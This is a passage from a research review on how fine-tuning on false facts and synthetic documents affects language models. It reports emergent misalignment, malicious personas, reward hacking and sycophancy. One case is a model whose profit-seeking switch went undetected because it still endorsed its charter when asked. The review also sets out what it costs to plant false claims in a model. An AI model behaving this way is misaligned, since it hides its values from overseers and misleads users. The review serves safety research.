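A model trained on bad health advice might simply learn to do harm, because such advice can hurt people. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested errors with no harmful content by training Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to arithmetic problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, then rewrote them three times with instructions to make them more wrong each time. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In examples from a smaller Qwen model, the mildest wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

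In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the most extreme. In all four areas, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the trained copy became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The team repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma.

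In the OpenAI results, by contrast, subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. This may be partly because the scoring excluded absurd or satirical answers, which the copies trained on obviously wrong advice gave more often. GPT-4o had also written both kinds of wrong answer on request, so the subtle ones may have contradicted what it had learned almost as strongly as the obvious ones did.

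### Stating one answer and favouring another

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to what they call internal inconsistency. When they asked the trained models open questions, the answers were about as wrong as the training data. But when the models had to choose between the true answer and five wrong ones, they still gave the true one more probability. A cake model in this state would write 450°F in a recipe but pick 350°F from a list. The more wrong the training answers were, the less the truth probe could distinguish answers like them from true ones. The disagreements among these three measures grew as the data became more wrong, and so did the misalignment.

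The training data contained no multiple-choice questions, so some of the inconsistency may only mean that the models learned the wrong answers in one format.

The team then changed one fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. They chose 12 facts that Qwen clearly believed, ranging from the result of the Brexit referendum to the identity of the largest ocean. For each fact, they had the model answer 120 questions under different prompts, removed the prompts, and trained copies on the answers. The prompts for Brexit worked like this:

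- For the true control, the prompt described what really happened and told the model that it was certain of this.
- For the "instructed-false" version, the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
- For the "immersive-false" version, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

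All the copies trained on false answers learned to state the false version. To find out how much of the original belief remained, the researchers used a truth probe to calculate

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive value means the true version still scores higher inside the model. Instructed-false copies with more surviving belief tended to be more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on a standard set of questions and 0.77 on a set from research at the UK AI Security Institute. Pluto showed more misalignment than its surviving belief would predict, and the 0.96 appears to leave it out. With only 12 facts, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the link is probably real but could be much weaker than it looks.

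The coherent story produced less misalignment than the instruction to assert a falsehood on all 12 facts in the standard questions and on 11 of 12 in the other set. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and it nearly disappeared for some recent news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. The method of implanting a falsehood may therefore matter most for long-established facts.

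Surviving belief doesn't explain everything, because the copies trained on the story were less misaligned even at the same level of surviving belief.

### Why would false answers make a model malicious?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose instead that the training brings out a malicious character the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They then looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential one seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

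Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These explanations are compatible. Some pretraining text was written by people who were mistaken and some by people who were lying, and the liars probably behave worse in other ways too. An answer the model disbelieves is more likely to come from a liar than from someone who made a mistake, so training on it might push the model toward a liar's other habits. Text that describes a coherent false world reads more like the work of someone sincere. This is speculation, but it would explain why both disbelief and framing matter.

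It would also suggest a problem with the single-fact experiment. The model wrote the instructed-false answers while following an instruction to deceive, so training on them may have passed on a deceptive manner along with the false claim. The two false versions differed enough in wording that a classifier that only counted words told them apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on facts it hadn't seen, where chance is 50%.

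A deceptive manner in the training text can't explain every case, though. The OpenAI team also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned without being given any text written by a deceptive model. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned another persona, such as a "bad boy".

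Misaligned models also seem to have changed more deeply than role-playing models. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures who held some false beliefs, such as that an aether carries light. They scored statements with a truth probe on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Role-play training raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by 0.05. In a misaligned version of the same model, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model maintained false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing models.

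The role-playing models stated claims that they still represented as false, which is much like internal inconsistency. If that inconsistency is enough to cause misalignment, these models should also be misaligned, at least when they aren't prompted to play a character. Testing this would be an easy way to distinguish the two explanations.

### Would a developer notice?

Screening the training data would probably not help. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran two content filters on the false datasets for seven facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of any dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. Both filters could detect harmful content, since they flagged at least 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

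The team also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track traits such as dishonesty. The false datasets scored higher than their true controls on dishonesty, manipulativeness and hallucination, so the method responded to falsehood. But the instructed-false and immersive-false versions scored similarly, and the scores didn't show which would do more harm. Only sycophancy differed clearly between the two on all seven facts, and that may reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification.

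General tests after training would not have revealed much either. For the two facts the team tested this way, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than those of the true controls. The reliable way to detect the problem was to ask the trained models unrelated questions and look for malicious answers.

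### Telling true from false

In the LessWrong probing study, training Llama models on false documents narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. In the eight-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the narrowing came from lower scores for truths. In the three-billion-parameter model, where the gap fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, it came mostly from higher scores for falsehoods. The effect remained when a new probe was fitted after training, so an outdated probe doesn't fully explain it.

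The evidence that falsehood caused this is fairly weak, since mathematics problems with no false claims narrowed the gap about as much. The two neutral datasets that left the gap unchanged contained ordinary conversations, which are much closer to a chat model's normal output than 40,000 articles about frozen butter are. In the larger model, the loss also grew with the number of documents, from 40,000 about cakes to 80,000 about location-dependent mathematics, so the amount of unusual text may matter more than the claims in it. A set of true documents from the same generator would be a much better control.

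### Telling real from invented

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model too likely to classify things as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether things such as Princess Diana, the Millennium Falcon and an invented drug called tavoxidine were real or fictional, and recorded the probability of "real". They use the term "reality drift" for a smaller gap in that probability between real things and fictional or made-up ones that the training documents never mentioned.

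They also measured how decisive a model's preferences were. They asked it to choose between pairs of items from a list of 500, estimated the probability P that it prefers one item to the other, and averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. A model that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always chooses the same item from a given pair scores 1.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, scored out of 100. "Hidden behaviour" documents describe a model with a quirk, such as promoting itself, and aren't meant to contradict known facts. "Grafting" means training the model on the documents before it has learned to be a chat assistant, then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant.

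| Training | Separation of real and made-up | General capability | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 79–81 | 65 |
| False facts, on the finished assistant | 67 | 64 | 31 |
| False facts, grafted | 81 | 78 | 60 |
| Hidden behaviour, on the finished assistant | 31 | 75 | 33 |
| Hidden behaviour, grafted | 70 | 78 | 45 |

The documents about hidden behaviours caused much more reality drift than the false facts did. Training on them raised the average probability assigned to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. This kind of damage therefore doesn't require contradicting known facts. Synthetic documents often describe invented companies and people confidently, and a model could easily learn from this that unfamiliar names usually refer to real things.

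Timing also matters a lot. Grafting avoided most of the damage from false facts, while the model asserted them almost as often (82%, compared with 93%). It also did far less damage than an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary method that had implanted the facts about equally well. In a separate experiment, a model trained on documents about concern for animal welfare before it was taught to be an assistant showed almost no reality drift. Starting each document with the masked marker that Slocum and colleagues used also removed much of the drift, but weakened the trained behaviour.

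Sutradhar and Roger found a similar loss in Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 copies, each on documents about one false fact, and tested them on names such as "the Zarethian Accord of 1847". The average probability the model assigned to such invented things being real rose from 0.01 to 0.34, and stayed at about 0.95 for real things. The gap between the two fell from 0.94 to 0.62. It fell only to 0.84 in the prompt-conditioned version, whose training covered many facts, some of them true, and some ordinary conversations. They trained no copies on single true facts, so this experiment can't show that falsehood caused the loss.

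Sutradhar and Roger found no loss of general capability in their models on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. Nutter and colleagues also tested instruction-following and the use of software tools, which may be why they found a 15-point loss. Training a finished assistant on plain documents seems to make it worse at acting as an assistant. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes models that no longer end their replies properly and run on into random text. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from one of OpenAI's open models and almost never in Kimi K2.5.

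### Is falsehood the cause, or disbelief?

Of these side effects, only emergent misalignment has good evidence from experiments that compare training on matched true and false data. Other studies that made this comparison, including Tian and Rizoiu's with the capital of Spain, have found little difference in general capability.

Even for misalignment, the true control has a weakness. The model wrote the true answers itself and already believed them, so it had almost nothing to learn from them, which is the ceiling problem again. The controls rule out the questions and the format as causes, but they don't show what happens when a model has to learn a truth it strongly disbelieves. Training on truths and falsehoods that the model initially finds equally improbable would settle this. If both misaligned the model equally, the cause would be disbelief rather than falsehood.

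An experiment by Clemente and colleagues with older models suggests that contradicting what a model has learned can make it forget unrelated facts. After learning facts about invented subjects, a small GPT-2 model retained about 93% of the unrelated facts it had learned first. When the new facts contradicted earlier ones, accuracy on those unrelated facts fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Neither set of new facts was true, so falsehood can't explain the difference.

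Contradicting facts also took longer to learn when the researchers updated all the weights, so the extra training might have caused the extra forgetting. But the extra forgetting also appeared when they used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact. The result may not carry over to current models, which store far more knowledge. The experiments on Qwen suggest that current models can learn a contradicting fact with little effect on MMLU.

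### What this means for correcting outdated facts

If the problem is that the model disbelieves what it is being taught, then training a model that firmly believes Tom Wolf is governor of Pennsylvania to name his successor, Josh Shapiro, could have much the same effect as training it on a false name. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this concern about updates, but their single-fact experiment tested only false updates. They also excluded events after the end of the model's training text, about which it had no firm belief.

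Real updates are probably less risky than instructed falsehoods, because they usually come with an explanation. A model that learns that Shapiro succeeded Wolf as governor can keep the fact that Wolf once held the office. Clemente and colleagues similarly note that people who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet still remember that it used to count as one. A developer could provide this kind of explanation by training on articles that describe what changed and when, instead of thousands of short answers that only give the new name. The immersive-false results are some evidence that this would help, although nobody has tested true updates in the same way.

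Developers may also be able to identify the risky updates in advance. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort facts into new, familiar and contradictory, using GPT-2's activations and gradients (the changes to its weights that a training example would cause). The best classifier was right about 95% of the time. After training, developers can check whether the model represents the new fact as true, for example with a truth probe, as well as whether it states the fact.

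If an update misaligns a model, the damage may be easy to reverse. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work in which misalignment no longer appeared on general tests after benign training but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who repairs a model this way should also test it on questions close to the subject of the update.

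## What follows for misuse and for lasting alignment?

If models strongly resisted training that contradicts well-known facts, it would be hard to train misinformation into them, and developers might be able to give good values the protection that those facts seem to have.

So far, a model's resistance to false claims looks unlikely to prevent misuse or make alignment last. Planting a false claim takes so little effort that this resistance won't deter anyone who controls the model's weights. Values that developers build in early influence later behaviour, but in one of the most demanding tests yet, 164 conflicting examples were enough to reverse a model's choices.

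### What it costs to plant a claim

Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 per claim to generate their 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and put the cost with GPT-4.1 Nano at about $16. Models usually began to assert a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so $4 to $20 worth of text from Haiku was often enough. (The computing cost of the training comes on top of this.)

Even if contradicting a known fact took ten times as much text, the documents for one claim would cost only $160 to $800. The measured penalties are much smaller. In the experiments by Clemente and colleagues, contradicting facts took twice as many passes through the data. In the toy model, a one-in-a-million claim needs 2.6 times as much training as a one-in-a-hundred claim to reach even odds. A tenfold penalty would matter more to someone who wanted to rewrite a thousand facts, because the documents would cost $160,000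 to $800,000, though a government could still afford that.

Training on more documents doesn't always deepen a model's belief, as the false law of gravity showed. But propagandists are more likely to care about recent events and obscure details than about physics, and claims about recent events and obscure details are the easiest to implant deeply.

### Who has to overcome the resistance?

A model's owner can change its answers without training it, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or by choosing which sources the model searches. Either is quicker than changing the weights, although models tend to drop claims that come only from a prompt when someone challenges them.

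Someone who fine-tunes an open model controls a copy of the weights and can easily pay for the training documents. Getting people to use the altered copy is harder. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service may have less control over the training. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations could implant a claim as effectively as documents did, but only when the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is standard practice, produced weaker belief.

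An outsider who can only publish text has the hardest task, because the text has to get into the training data, get past the developer's filters and compete with whatever else the data contain on the subject. A model's resistance to being trained away from consensus facts matters most for this kind of attack, but much of the protection comes from true text in the same training mix rather than from what the model learned earlier.

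The documented changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are examples of what an owner can do. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), the AI researcher Simon Willison discovered that Grok checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This influence came through retrieval. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another case, in which xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. That sounds like a change to its instructions rather than its weights. Limited searches up to December 2026 found no documented case in which xAI changed Grok's factual answers through training, so Grok provides little evidence about whether models resist being trained on falsehoods.

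### State-linked text that chatbots find by searching

Some outsiders are trying to influence chatbots on a large scale. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned networks of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. It reportedly created at least three sites resembling Wikipedia, which their hosting company later blocked. For a project aimed at Germany, it planned about 200,000 web pages.

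That is five times as many documents as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. But the agency's pages would presumably cover many claims and compete with everything else in German on the same subjects. The leaked plans are evidence of intent, but they are not evidence of any effect on a model's training.

Where researchers have found such material in chatbots' answers, retrieval mostly explains it. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. About 35% of the answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with about 10% of those in English and 4% of those in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

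InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study in which the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation founded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Another 31% used its narratives without naming the source, and 52% directly refuted them. Demos particularly highlights false material on reputable-looking sites, which chatbots find through web search. The article also mentions an earlier report by NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, that a Russian network called Pravda was flooding the internet with Kremlin narratives for language models to use.

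Models are most vulnerable to false claims on subjects that reputable outlets haven't covered. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that, on such subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The questions targeted gaps in news coverage, so this figure isn't a general error rate. It does suggest that the balance of true and false text matters in search as well as in training, because a false page has the most influence when nobody has published a true one. Publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would help in both cases.

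### State media that reaches the training data

The strongest evidence that outside text has changed models through training comes from Waight and colleagues, and it concerns ordinary state media more than covert campaigns. They compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

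To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited China's "people's democracy".

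Training clearly caused the change in this experiment, but the result is weak evidence about how strongly models resist being trained away from consensus facts. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the new training had little to overcome in that language, and there is no settled answer to how favourably a model should describe a government. The evidence for commercial models is less direct. They could complete distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, and GPT-3.5 described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

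In the toy model, a government that controls its media can add supporting pages through scripted news and remove contradicting ones through censorship. An outsider without that power can only add pages. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

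A developer can also use pretraining to prevent misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed the 8–9% of documents that contained at least two blocklisted terms. The models knew much less about the filtered subjects, and their general capabilities did not noticeably suffer.

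The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text covering the subjects they had missed. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

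The 300 million token figure comes from an attempt to teach the models a whole field, about which they had no contrary beliefs. It isn't comparable to the one to five million tokens it takes to implant a false claim. The models were hard to change because they had so much to learn, which is also why PaLM 2 learned unknown facts slowly.

Getting the right text may be harder than the training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. But the biology text they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. A language model can generate 40,000 documents about a false baking temperature for $80, whereas accurate laboratory knowledge requires experts.

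Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds by searching. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

### Replacing dangerous knowledge with falsehoods

A developer could also go further and try to fill the gap with plausible errors. Wang, Griffin and colleagues tried this in 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues describe their work as a successful proof of concept. O'Brien and colleagues then tried it on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their biology dataset twice, once with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and once with radical changes, and added the results to the last phase of pretraining.

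The models learned the real material slightly more slowly during later attacks, but there was no convincing sign that adding the false documents worked better than filtering alone. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions. They also suspect that the errors did not form a coherent picture, because Claude had rewritten each document separately, without a shared universe context.

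If someone did manage to prevent misuse by training a model to give false answers, a legitimate vaccine researcher would also receive confident wrong answers. These are worse than a refusal because nothing warns the researcher to look elsewhere. Training a model to contradict what it knows can also make it misaligned. Filtering the relevant facts out of the training data first should reduce that risk, since the model would have no firm belief to contradict, but nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic has studied an alternative that doesn't involve deception, in which a model stores knowledge that has both helpful and harmful uses in separate modules that a developer can switch on or off.

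### From facts to values

The hope that values could last as facts do rests on an argument like this:

1. Well-known facts usually survive later training on other subjects.
2. They survive because a huge and varied body of text supports them, and because they fit with other things the model knows.
3. Developers mostly teach values late and with much less data, which is partly why a few examples can remove refusals.
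4. So if pretraining supported a model's values as broadly as it supports the boiling point of water, those values would last too.

The first step is true, but facts survive training on other subjects much better than they survive training that contradicts them. At best, then, the analogy suggests that a model's values could withstand ordinary fine-tuning, but not an attacker.

The external world also doesn't keep confirming values as it does facts. Cakes still bake well at 350°F, so people keep publishing recipes with that temperature, and a developer who updates a model with new text automatically gets fresh support for the fact. Nothing similar guarantees a supply of text in which AI systems accept being switched off, although this objection is weaker for values such as honesty, which people write about all the time. And while a cook who follows a false recipe gets a burnt cake, a model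 that puts profit before fairness may never encounter anything that counts as a failed prediction.

Support from a large body of text also doesn't favour good values over bad ones. Coherent falsehoods can survive debate and scrutiny, so a harmful value with equally coherent support might last just as well. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted only facts and that many safety applications might need normative beliefs.

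Some evidence already suggests that knowledge and behaviour respond differently to early training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data with toxic text filtered out, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. A handful of examples could be enough to make a model rude even if it has read very few insults, but not enough to teach it virology.

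### Alignment during pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it behaves. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems behaved well in the text added for one model and badly in the text added for the other.

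Each test question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any chat training. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in the first set of questions but not about those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
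| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two added sets of documents were about the same size, and the ordinary model started near the middle of the scale, so this compares the two directions fairly well, though for behaviour rather than facts. On the first set of questions, the aligned documents removed 80% of the misaligned answers, while the misaligned documents removed only 11% of the aligned ones. The reason is unclear, but ordinary web text may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that more of them add little.

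The advantage survived chat training. With a system prompt that called for good behaviour, the model trained on early text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on early text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so early text doesn't simply determine how a model turns out.

Values may not have to be trained in early. Adding 500 million tokens of aligned documents in the final 1% of base training led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after chat training. Spreading about ten times as many tokens throughout base training led to a rate of 13.2%, only slightly better. This is convenient for developers, who can apply the method to an existing model, but it also suggests that recent text has much more effect per token than early text.

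The method lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. The models also answered questions by picking between two described actions, which is closer to asking what an AI should do than to watching what it does.

### How 164 examples reversed a model's choices

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models' actions in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining comes between pretraining and chat training, and in it a developer trains the model on many selected documents. The researchers invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign ships' crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had the least work. They trained others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the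 cheapest crew.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew. When they tested the largest, GLM-4.5-Air, on cases where the rules pick different crews, it mostly followed whichever rule it had read about. They then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the other rule.

| Documents in midtraining | Choices that match the documents, no conflicting examples | With 2% conflicting examples |
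|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The toy model offers a simple explanation. An example in which both rules agree isn't evidence for either, so only the 164 conflicting examples in the fine-tuning data showed what to do when the rules disagree. No other examples contradicted them, much as nothing contradicted the 250 poisoned documents that taught models to respond to a trigger. The explanation also fits what happened when the researchers instead made 10% of the examples favour the charter and 10% favour profit, which weakened both learned motivations. The charter motivation may have been more fragile because choosing the lowest price is a much simpler rule.

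In conversation, the model that had switched to pursuing profit still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. This is the result that bears most directly on the argument from facts to values, because the same documents had taught the model both facts about the charter and a motivation to follow it, and only the facts remained. A developer who checked the model's values by asking about them would not have noticed the switch.

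Reinforcement learning weakened the motivation too. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. Models that reasoned visibly sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

The documents were also a poor substitute for examples of the behaviour. When the fine-tuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, training on documents about the charter raised adherence to the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing dispatchers applying them.

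An invented charter is a harsh test because it lacks the support that trillions of tokens of human writing give to honesty or kindness. The researchers also ran most conditions only once. But they midtrained on up to a billion tokens, and changing the fine-tuning examples still affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

### When values have lasted

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which principles their documents described. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the effects of such documents can survive reinforcement learning. They also cite work at OpenAI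 in which the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can make good behaviour last. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning on beneficial traits. Both versions then received harmful fine-tuning on health. The table shows how far their scores fell on three broader alignment tests.

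| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with the developer's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On the health tests themselves, the training reduced the average damage by only 0.07. It mostly stopped harmful behaviour from spreading to other subjects and did little to stop the model from learning it. The protection may not be specific to beneficial traits, since, according to the paper, large amounts of reinforcement learning may entrench behaviour more generally. Because this training came late, its success suggests that early pretraining isn't the only way to make values persist.

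### Persistence protects mistakes too

Whatever makes a model hard to corrupt could also make its errors hard to fix. A model that resists changes to well-supported facts will be slow to learn that Pennsylvania has a new governor. If someone has planted a false claim with enough varied and coherent text, the model may keep asserting it even when a developer or user argues against it. Waight and colleagues cite work suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model.

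*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven versions of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related questions, on 108 models that already behaved badly in some way. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developer scores it. But it strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

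Developers can also choose the wrong values or write them down badly, and the mistake will be hard to correct if the model holds those values as firmly as it holds facts like the boiling point of water. An owner with bad intentions could also use the same techniques, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge.

### What developers should do

Someone who thinks that broad support makes values last would put most of their effort into base training. They would write many varied documents in which AI systems behave well for good reasons, filter out dangerous knowledge, and accept a small loss of general ability. They would also need to get the values right before training begins, since changing them later should be hard if the theory is true.

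Developers who think the latest training usually overrides earlier training would worry more about the data in each update. For facts, they would include plenty of accurate text on every subject where the new data might contain falsehoods. For values, they would include examples at every stage of training that show what to do when goals conflict, because if the examples are ambiguous, any conflicting data that gets in determines which goal the model favours. They would also retest behaviour after each stage by giving models tasks, not by asking them what they believe.

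Someone mainly concerned about correcting mistakes would keep facts that may change outside the weights where possible, in sources the model can look up and cite. They would also keep records and earlier copies of the model so that developers can undo a bad update, and they would be wary of entrenching any value they can't yet test well.

Developers can combine these approaches, but budgets are limited, and the best split depends on how well early support for a value protects it from later reversal. Researchers could measure this by giving models increasing amounts of early support and counting how many conflicting examples it takes to reverse the behaviour each time. If that number rises in proportion to the support, investing in base training makes sense even against a determined attacker. If it stays near a few hundred, as it might if the toy model is right, developers would do better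 to spend the money on controlling who can fine-tune the model and checking what goes into the data.
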